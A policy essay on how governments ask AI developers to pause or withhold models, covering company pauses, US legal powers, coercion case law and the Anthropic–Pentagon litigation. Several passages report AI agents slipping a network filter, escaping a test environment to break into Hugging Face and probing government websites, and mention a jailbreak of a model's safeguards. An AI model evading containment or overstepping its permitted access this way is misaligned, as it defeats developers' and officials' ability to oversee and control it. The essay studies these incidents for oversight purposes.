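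On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader pause in its work. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results) for two weeks on models meant for deployment, and it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. The pause did not cover all research, and OpenAI kept its existing products on sale. In its first disclosure, in July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its tighter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". The slowdown can't have been severe, because the company began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

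A wider pause came later that month. According to an account relayed by the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had better safeguards. The pause, as worded, did not cover less capable models. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites in the summer. This time safety concerns also stopped a major launch. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October.

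Anthropic acted before any particular incident forced it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but the Associated Press story mentions only the delay in training.

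Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the shares had fallen the week before, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the rise as a rebound, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

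These pauses are encouraging, but a government could not count on getting the same by asking. The companies chose what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic delayed a training run that had not started, which is easier than shutting down a system that customers rely on. OpenAI acted after its own agents had caused an embarrassing series of incidents, and it could judge the danger from its own records. A company would have less reason to stop if a rival had caused the incident.

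A request also gets harder to sustain as the costs build up. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a pause costs a company $10 million a week, and that avoiding retaliation and protecting its reputation are together worth $40 million to it. The company would accept a pause of up to four weeks. To get a longer one, officials would need to show that the danger was still serious, persuade the company's rivals to wait too, or threaten something worse. Japan's governors had the same problem during the pandemic.

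### Three emergencies

How much a request can achieve depends heavily on who controls the model.

Suppose a developer has released a *hosted* model, which users reach over the internet and which runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. A month later, testers find a technique that bypasses its safeguards and gets it to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Officials know to call the developer, which can block the technique, limit the model to vetted customers or turn it off. The developer can also search its records for anyone who has already used the technique. Officials can try the technique themselves to see whether the fix works. If the alarm proves false, the developer can switch the model back on.

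A request still has limits here. The developer can't take back answers that users have saved. Turning the model off could disrupt a hospital or a utility that depends on it, and it achieves little if a competitor's model gives the same help. Anthropic made a version of that last argument about Fable 5 in June. A request can be useful despite these limits, but they are reasons to choose it carefully and perhaps to send it to several companies.

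Agents acting on outside networks are harder to contain. If their model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can cut them off there, but it can't remove everything they have left on other people's systems, such as programs, stolen passwords and new accounts. In the Hugging Face attack, agents used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI also had to work with the company whose software they had exploited to get out. Officials would therefore need to make requests to the developer, the victims and any service the agents had used, all at the same time. They would also need to act quickly, given how far the agents got in 13 hours. Requests could still do a lot of good, because most victims want to repair their systems and mainly need someone to tell them what happened.

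The worst case is a model whose *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, have been published, because anyone who downloads them can run the model on suitable computers. When Hugging Face responded to the attack, its investigators first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the commands looked malicious. The investigators then downloaded GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Their use was legitimate, but no provider could have blocked a criminal from doing the same thing.

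If a dangerous capability turns up in a model like this, officials can ask the developer to stop distributing it and ask websites to remove it, but they can't find everyone who already has a copy. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 percent agree to delete them, 100 people still have copies they can share. Officials might also ask cloud companies not to run the model, which would inconvenience people without powerful computers. They would probably do better to ask for help with defences, for example by asking software companies to fix the flaws that the model can find. A request not to publish the weights could have worked well only before their release.

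| Step | Hosted model | Agents on outside networks | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The developer can search its records | The victim may notice first, without knowing whose agents they are | Nobody sees private use |
| Decide | Officials can test the model | The facts may change by the hour | Officials can test the model |
| Reach the right people | The developer, and perhaps its cloud partners | The developer, the victims and the services in between | Everyone who has a copy |
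| Secure compliance | The developer can turn the model off | The developer can stop the agents, but others must clean up | The developer can stop distributing it, but others can keep using it |
| Verify | Users can see whether the model still works | Each victim can check its own systems | Nobody can count the copies |
| Sustain | Harder once rivals offer a similar model | Until owners have removed what the agents left | Copies can last indefinitely |

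Either of the easier cases can become the hardest one if someone steals the model's weights. A thief who copies a hosted model no longer needs the developer to run it. The same would be true of agents that copied their own weights to outside computers, though OpenAI did not report this in the July attack.

### Which laws could back up a request?

American officials have three main powers that could stand behind a request, but Congress designed none of them for stopping a dangerous AI model.

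*Export controls* have the best record, because the order of 12 June took two Anthropic models off the market within hours. Deliberate violations can bring fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. But because these controls cover only transfers to foreign persons, a developer with an all-American staff could in principle keep training a model and testing it internally. The Commerce Department's rules also generally exclude published technology and software, so they offer little help once a model's weights are published.

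Officials could use the *Defense Production Act* of 1950 indirectly, by placing priority defence orders for so much of a data centre's computing capacity that a developer's training run had to wait. The Act also lets the government control the distribution of supplies, and Commerce Department regulations allow it to tell a company not to take certain actions. But the regulations are about allocating scarce goods for defence, and a court might not accept that they allow officials to stop a company from running its own software.

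The Act is better suited to getting information. The Biden administration relied on it in 2023 when it required developers to report their safety tests, the requirement Trump later rescinded. The Act is a fairly weak threat, since the maximum criminal penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But unlike a request, it protects companies from liability for damage caused by obeying an order issued under it. A developer that withdraws a model because an official asked might have to defend itself against customers who say it broke their contracts.

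*Emergency economic powers* come mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the president declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He could use this power against foreign thieves who had stolen a model's weights, or companies that helped them. It would be hard to use if a San Francisco company's AI agents attacked an American victim. The Act also exempts informational materials. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, and someone who distributed model weights would probably invoke it too.

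These powers give the most support to requests about hosted models with American developers, which are already the most likely to succeed. They help much less against agents that have already reached other networks, and hardly at all against copies on private computers. After the July attack, two members of the House proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down such models, according to The Straits Times' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident*. That would fill some of the gap but wouldn't help anyone identify the developer.

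Even when a legal power clearly applies, officials have to draft an order that fits the facts. They can make a request in the meantime, but the company may spend those hours negotiating over it, so officials need to decide beforehand how long they will wait.

### Hotlines, deadlines and drills

Two years before the Hugging Face attack, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposed ways to prepare for such emergencies. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI speeds up research until the company loses control of the AI. Some employees are worried, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. To deal with this, the paper suggests regular government interviews with developers' staff and a hotline answered by people who understand AI threats. It also proposes basing auditors inside the companies, like the inspectors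 who work at American nuclear plants.

The auditors would probably have been the most helpful of these ideas in 2026. A hotline depends on someone deciding to call, and OpenAI's on-call staff did not think the June alert even justified stopping a test. An auditor with access to the same alerts might have disagreed, and would not have had to worry about delaying the company's research. But one auditor could easily miss a few strange messages among thousands of test runs, so the government would need a reliable way to flag serious alerts to the auditor.

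To help officials decide, Wasil and colleagues propose written plans with triggers, meaning specific events that would start a response. They also want a dedicated emergency unit to alert national security advisers, and a clear division of responsibility between agencies. The need for that division was obvious in June, when the Commerce Department and two White House offices were all involved in the release of GPT-5.6.

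Ortega (2025) proposes compulsory reporting in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. Before releasing a model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could then coordinate emergency containment. After investigating, it could require all relevant developers to improve their security.

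This broad definition would have helped in May. If OpenAI had claimed that its test environment kept agents off the internet, the escape that its staff noticed around 26 May would have disproved the claim. A report by 27 May would have given officials about 45 days before the main break-in at Hugging Face. But Ortega's scheme covers only publicly released models, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use. He notes that developers could, in principle, write such cases for internal models too.

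Zhang and colleagues report that California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York's law allows 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack doesn't appear to have put anyone at imminent risk of physical harm, so California's 24-hour rule probably would not have applied. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were involved, so a five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July, by which time it had already made their involvement public.

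China has a more detailed plan for the response itself. Its guidelines for generative AI divide security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers should also commit in advance to specific safety measures if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Officials could then make a request more easily, because they would be asking the company to do what it had already said it would do.

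Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular drills, which could reveal problems that a written plan would miss. The July attack spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and OpenAI's alert came on a Sunday. A realistic drill might also start on a weekend, when a government official would call a developer's duty officer and ask the company to stop every copy of a harmless test model and report when it had finished. Organisers could time the response, then look for any copies still running.

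## When does a request become unlawful coercion?

American officials may ask a company for almost anything and argue hard for it, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to suppress speech they couldn't lawfully ban. Judges use the *coercion test* to tell persuasion from an unlawful threat. They developed it in cases about paperbacks, classified adverts and insurance, so applying it to an AI developer takes some guesswork.

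### From paperbacks to gun insurance

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to keep obscene and violent publications away from young people. The commission could not ban a book or prosecute anyone, but it wrote to distributors on official stationery, naming titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of these notices. The commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done, and the firm withdrew the books.

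Four publishers sued, and in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. Silverstein could have ignored every notice without breaking the law, but the Court found that the distributor had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard an official's "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court also objected that the commission had in effect suppressed books without asking a judge whether they were obscene. It left officials free to advise a distributor privately if they were genuinely trying to help it stay within the law.

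The official in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) had even less power over the companies he wrote to. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, believed that adult adverts on the website Backpage helped sex traffickers. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop processing payments for the adverts, and cited federal money-laundering law. Both companies cut off Backpage within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop, even though he had no authority to regulate either company, because he had hinted that they might face prosecution. Visa said it had never felt threatened. Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight because he doubted that a Visa executive would admit to being afraid of a sheriff.

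The Supreme Court considered government coercion again in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed insurance policies for its members, and some of the policies broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in February 2018, soon after a mass shooting at a Florida school. She allegedly told them that her department would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's for violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. In April she advised the insurers and banks she regulated to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

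The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described unconstitutional coercion. Vullo could criticise the NRA and punish real violations, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish the group for its views. The justices discussed four factors that lower courts had used to recognise a threat:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the company
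- whether the company understood the message as a threat
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No single factor is decisive, and a threat can be implicit. An offer of leniency can also count as a threat, because it implies harsher treatment for a firm that refuses. The NRA won on the principle but got no damages, because an appeals court gave Vullo immunity in July 2025. The court thought the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

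### Why users find it harder to sue

A firm that has received a threat is in the best position to rely on *Vullo*, because it knows what the official said and what it lost by complying. Vullo put pressure on insurers rather than on the NRA, but the link between that pressure and the harm to the NRA was fairly plain, because she had singled the group out by name and insurers then dropped it.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court threw out an injunction they had won, ruling six to three that none of them had standing, the personal stake needed to sue. It did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that a platform was likely to restrict one of them soon because of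 something an official did. They could not show this, because the platforms had often followed their own judgement and their contacts with officials had become less frequent by the time the plaintiffs sued.

The Court also held that the users could not sue as readers of other people's posts without a specific connection to the person silenced. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that one user had shown enough to sue and that White House officials had coerced Facebook.

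The case went back to Louisiana, where the trial judge let the plaintiffs look for better evidence. In March 2026 they settled with the Trump administration. For ten years, the agreement bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening social-media companies to make them remove protected speech. It leaves the Supreme Court's ruling on standing untouched, so the next users who sue will have the same difficulty establishing standing.

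If a security company left off the approved list had sued over the limited launch of GPT-5.6, it could easily have linked the restriction to the government, because OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request. But the preview lasted only 13 days, after which a court had no future harm to prevent. Damages would have been just as hard to get. A federal statute lets people sue state and local officials, such as Vullo and Dart, for violating constitutional rights, but no equivalent statute covers federal officials. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper claim damages from a border agent who had allegedly retaliated against him for complaining. OpenAI would have faced the same obstacle if it had sought damages.

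### Was the GPT-5.6 request coercive?

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to launch until more agencies had signed off | Another unnamed source says he only wanted to be sure of the testing |
| Authority | Lutnick's department had imposed export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier | The White House offices that made the request had no evident power to stop a launch |
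| OpenAI's understanding | Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer | Altman later described a collaborative exchange |
| Adverse consequences | OpenAI called the preview the best path to wider availability, which implies that refusing would have gone worse | Nobody has reported that an official mentioned a penalty |

The argument that the request was coercive depends on context. Silverstein's notices show that officials can threaten a firm while thanking it, and a developer that has just seen a competitor lose two products in an afternoon can recognize the danger without an explicit threat. The later talk of collaboration is weak evidence against coercion, for the reason Posner gave, since OpenAI still needs these officials' goodwill.

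On what is publicly known, however, the argument that the request to OpenAI was persuasion seems somewhat stronger, though a single email mentioning export controls could reverse that. If an order against one company turned every later request to its competitors into a threat, officials who had used a power once could hardly ask for anything again. The request also seems to have been less specific than the approaches by Vullo, who allegedly offered Lloyd's a bargain, and Dart, who cited a crime. OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the order against Anthropic, and it had its own safety reasons for a gradual release.

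Even with such an email, OpenAI would have to show more than pressure. Vullo allegedly wanted to punish the NRA for its advocacy, whereas the officials who approached OpenAI were worried about a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI could rely on *Vullo* only if withholding a model counts as suppressing speech.

### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

No court has settled this. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, divide a language model into parts and reach a different answer for each. They start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government treated such software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, which Bernstein said stopped him from discussing his work at conferences or online. In 1999 a panel of appeals judges ruled 2–1 that his source code, which programmers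 can read, was protected expression. The court then withdrew the ruling so more judges could hear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did.

The majority did not extend its reasoning to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think a model's weights are closer to object code, because they instruct a computer and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They consider training algorithms much more likely to qualify as speech, since engineers write them, read them and argue about them. They also expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model as that person's own speech, but they doubt that the model itself has speech rights.

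One objection is that a language model exists to produce expression, so its functional parts are hard to separate from its expressive ones. Another is that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though the foreign authors had no constitutional rights. A customer could likewise argue for a right to receive a model's answers.

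Judges might accept all that and still allow the government to delay a model that can attack computers. They are more lenient when officials restrict something for reasons unrelated to its message. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, because Congress was worried about China collecting users' data. Officials who delayed GPT-5.6 because it could find software flaws could make a similar argument. Their argument would be much weaker if they asked a developer to change what its model said about a politician. The Center for American Progress suspects that the administration could secretly demand such changes as a condition of release, but it gives no example.

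Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for models would probably survive a First Amendment challenge if it had proper procedural safeguards, but that Congress would have to create it. OpenAI got no published criteria, no formal reasons and no right of appeal. If a court found that officials had coerced the company into withholding speech, this informality would count against the government, as it did against Rhode Island's commission.

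Publishing research has stronger legal protection than launching a product. Mark and Scher say that if the government banned a company from publishing a paper, courts would treat the ban as a classic prior restraint (a ban on speech before it happens) and presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A 1979 case came close to testing that standard. A judge temporarily stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

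Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore make a good case against an order not to publish their cryptography findings. But the NSA reportedly asked them to pause the research itself, and it is less clear that doing mathematics in private counts as speech. Mark and Scher also warn that courts may give commercial research less protection than academic work.

### When is there a decision for a court to set aside?

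A company that can't show a violation of free speech might argue instead that officials exceeded their powers. It would usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the American statute on how agencies make decisions, which lets a court set aside an unlawful "final agency action". The Supreme Court held in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that an action is final only if the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences.

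A pure request fails the second condition. If OpenAI had ignored the government and launched on 26 June, it would have broken no rule, so a judge would have had no decision to annul. A White House official insisted that the timing of the launch was entirely up to OpenAI, which is also the government's best legal argument. A challenge could also fail because the Act doesn't cover the president and may not cover every office in the White House.

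But judges do look past the form of a message. In 2003 a federal appeals court reviewed a press release in which the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would not consider certain studies that tested pesticides on human volunteers. The release was binding in practice, because manufacturers could no longer rely on those studies. In 2019 another appeals court allowed herring fishermen to challenge orders from the National Park Service, which had never suggested that obeying was optional.

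On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". The government later admitted that no statute authorized such a ban, and argued that the post therefore couldn't have had legal consequences. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She reasoned that if an agency could avoid review by pointing out that it lacked the power to act, nobody could ever challenge it for exceeding its powers.

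Lin treated the post as final because a cabinet secretary had written it in definite terms and demanded immediate compliance. He could also enforce it quietly by giving future contracts to other companies. She was stricter about the evidence on some agencies that had begun to drop Anthropic's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, had suspended access only "until further guidance", and she found too little evidence that it had reached a final decision.

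Lin's reasoning could help a developer that gets a firm instruction by telephone. If Lutnick did tell Altman not to launch before more agencies had signed off, he too was a cabinet secretary giving a definite instruction, with a power he could use later. But OpenAI would have to prove what he said, and the government would reply that he had only given advice. A district court's ruling also doesn't bind other judges.

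A formal order is easier to identify than an informal request, but not always easier to challenge. The 2018 export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. To challenge the order of 12 June, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that it violated the Constitution or plainly went beyond the statute.

### What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon

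Hegseth's post ended a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 his department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic that it wanted the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth posted his ban about an hour later. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

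Unlike most backstop threats, this one set a deadline and named a penalty. Anthropic estimated that the penalty could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California it argued that the government had retaliated against it for speaking out. To win, it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

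Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government said it had acted because the company's position on the contract made it untrustworthy, not because of anything Amodei said in public. The court found that hard to reconcile with the record. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In the memorandum justifying the designation, an official complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, the same official emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

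Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Doing so might have made a difference, because the memorandum assumed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later stopped defending. The statute didn't fit the dispute either, because it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that argues openly about contract terms.

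The case in Washington went the other way. The federal appeals court there refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The statute in that case is broader because it covers manipulation of a product by "any person". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority thought Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, whether or not the company meant any harm.

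The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

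Lin's account of the motive is more convincing, at least for the measures she reviewed. If the department had simply wanted a more flexible supplier, it could have ended the contract, as Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do. It did not need to stop military contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. The Washington judges' reasoning is stronger on the department's own purchases. An army can reasonably want assurance that its software will work as instructed, a point made by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026).

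### What a firm risks by refusing

Japanese law forbids officials to penalise a firm for refusing guidance. American law has no such general rule, so a firm has to show that the government violated some other right. Anthropic's best claim in California depended on the company having argued with the Pentagon in public. A company that declines a request in a private phone call and then loses a contract has a much weaker case. Going public strengthens the legal case, but it may also provoke officials who can harm the company.

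The government also has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Even Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government can therefore lawfully punish a developer with large federal contracts more easily than one without them, which gives it leverage like that Japanese ministries once had through permits and import quotas. The Washington ruling increases this leverage, because a safeguard that officials dislike can now count as a supply-chain risk. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that this will discourage developers from building safeguards at all. That may overstate the effect on companies that sell mostly to the public, but a developer that depends on defence work would have to take the risk seriously.

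Neither ruling decides the case of a company that refuses to delay a launch. The Pentagon was negotiating over a product it wanted to buy, whereas the officials who approached OpenAI wanted to limit sales to everyone else. If OpenAI had refused and those officials had cancelled its contracts, it could have cited Lin's ruling only by showing that it had also spoken out.

Suing brought Anthropic some quick relief, as Lin blocked the measures before her within 17 days. But the company needed to win both cases, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the second designation remained in force despite the permanent injunction in California. Defence contractors still had to keep Claude out of the work that designation covered.

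On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

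## Who answers for a request, and what rules would help?

Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court because Hegseth had turned his demand into formal decisions. When a developer agrees to a request, usually nobody sues, and officials may never have to explain why they made the request. The American system for reviewing new AI models makes it even harder to hold anyone to account, because the public can't read its rules.

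### The unpublished framework

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to discuss the review framework that Executive Order 14409 called for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the framework but that the administration does not plan to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know what level of capability triggers a review or which "trusted partners" get early access to a model.

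Leaks have revealed some of the framework's terms. It reportedly applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk. A developer can submit a nearly finished model, which officials from several agencies then review in a high-security environment. Even the company's employees may have only limited access to the model during the review. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", so a company that attended might still not know whether its next model qualified.

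Critics of the framework want different things. David Sacks, whose phone call helped stop the first version of the executive order in May, reportedly feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, believes this is already happening "behind closed doors". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable AI rules, does not object to a rulebook but wants it to be public.

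Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary scheme can become the template for a compulsory one, but they worry more about having no settled process, because the government then acts on impulse and policy depends on whoever spoke to the president last. They would rather have rules that people can contest now than rules written in a panic later.

They made this argument in May, and events in June supported only part of it. Trump signed the order they wanted, but ten days later, with the framework's deadline still seven weeks away, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic in just the hurried way they had feared. Evidently, a promised process doesn't restrain officials until it exists, and companies that weren't briefed can't rely on a process they haven't seen.

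The case for informal requests is that they are fast, secret and easy to reverse. An official can make a request in an afternoon, without describing a dangerous flaw in a public document, and withdraw it the next day if it proves mistaken. Altman called the talks over GPT-5.6 "a very productive process", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, and said both sides would learn how to do it better. He still needed the officials' goodwill when he said this, but the advantages of informal requests are real. It is unclear how many of them would remain if officials also had to keep records and give reasons.

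### No record and no reasons

The public learned about the GPT-5.6 request from unnamed sources and then from OpenAI. Less is known about the reported request to Anthropic on 12 June. Even members of Congress had to ask whether officials had made it.

When a government doesn't explain its actions, companies also have a harder time avoiding the same problem. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, the government and the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. A source told Axios that a common scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. The Commerce Department never published an explanation, so a developer preparing a launch today still can't look up what went wrong in June.

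Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret. A description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and developers who knew exactly what was in the NSA's classified tests might train their models to do well on them. But attackers learn almost nothing from the name of the official who made a request, the length of the delay or its end date.

The simplest remedy is to make officials put requests in writing. In Japan the company has to ask for this, but the rule would work better if officials had to do it automatically. They could still call first, as long as they sent an email within a day giving the model, the action the government wanted, the reason and the name of the official responsible. The email should also state any legal power that officials might use if the company refused, or say that there was none.

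Officials could then log each request and publish the entry after a delay. If the delay were 90 days from the end of the restriction, the public would have seen the entry on GPT-5.6 on 7 October 2026, early enough to discuss it before the midterm elections. By then OpenAI had released the model and begun releasing its successor, so the entry would have revealed little that was still sensitive.

A fixed delay before disclosure wouldn't suit the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research, since organisations may take years to replace weak encryption. Officials should be able to extend the delay in such cases, but someone outside the agency should check that the reason still holds. Meanwhile, officials could publish the number of requests, as Britain's DSMA Committee already does for requests for advice about military secrets.

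Some officials would try to get around the rule by phoning developers instead of sending an email. Congress could make this riskier by also requiring developers to record any government contact that led them to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Investigators could then compare two accounts. This would have helped in June, when Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether anyone had answered the phone.

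### No court and no committee

Judges have no decision to annul when a government only makes a request, and the people it affects often can't show that they have the right to sue. Congress has been a weak substitute for the courts. The Center for American Progress mentions that several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework, but senators can't compel an answer with a letter.

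Democrats in Congress should find it easier to get answers from January 2027, because they won control of both chambers in November and committee chairs can issue subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that his party would have to "plant new forests" to print them all. A bipartisan group of House members has also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to look into incidents quickly and tell Congress what caused them. But the caucus would rely on its members' contacts in industry and government, so it would be another informal channel.

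Since the Commerce Department took two models off the market, it has been harder to argue that a company doesn't need a judge to protect it from a request it can refuse. Congress can hold hearings whenever it likes, but a majority from the president's party may not want to. Automatic notice would help. If officials had to send the relevant committees a copy of every request to hold back or withdraw a model within three days of making it, the minority would see it too. Officials could put the sensitive parts in a classified annex.

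Notifying legislators can still achieve very little. President Bush's administration briefed a few congressional leaders on the NSA's secret surveillance after 2001, but they could not discuss it with most of their colleagues or staff, and the programme continued. The committees would need technical staff with clearance to read the annex, and enough time to question the officials before the restriction ended.

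An expiry date would provide a crude review even if nobody outside the government took an interest. If every request lapsed after 14 days, officials would have to write a new one, with up-to-date reasons, to keep a restriction in place. The 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 would have needed no renewal, but an expiry date matters more when nobody knows how long the danger will last, as with the Hamaoka reactors.

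### Who gets early access?

Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to a source of Nolan's. Smaller developers worry that a few dominant firms are shaping rules that will apply to everyone. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a different problem, because the framework appears to leave them out.

It is hard to tell whether leaving open-weight developers out of the reviews helps or hurts them. They face fewer obstacles to a launch and may catch up with the leaders while officials review the leaders' models. But customers may prefer a closed model that seems to have the government's approval, and some open-weight developers don't know whether they could submit a model for review. The omission is also odd from a security standpoint, since open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are among those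 that worry US officials most.

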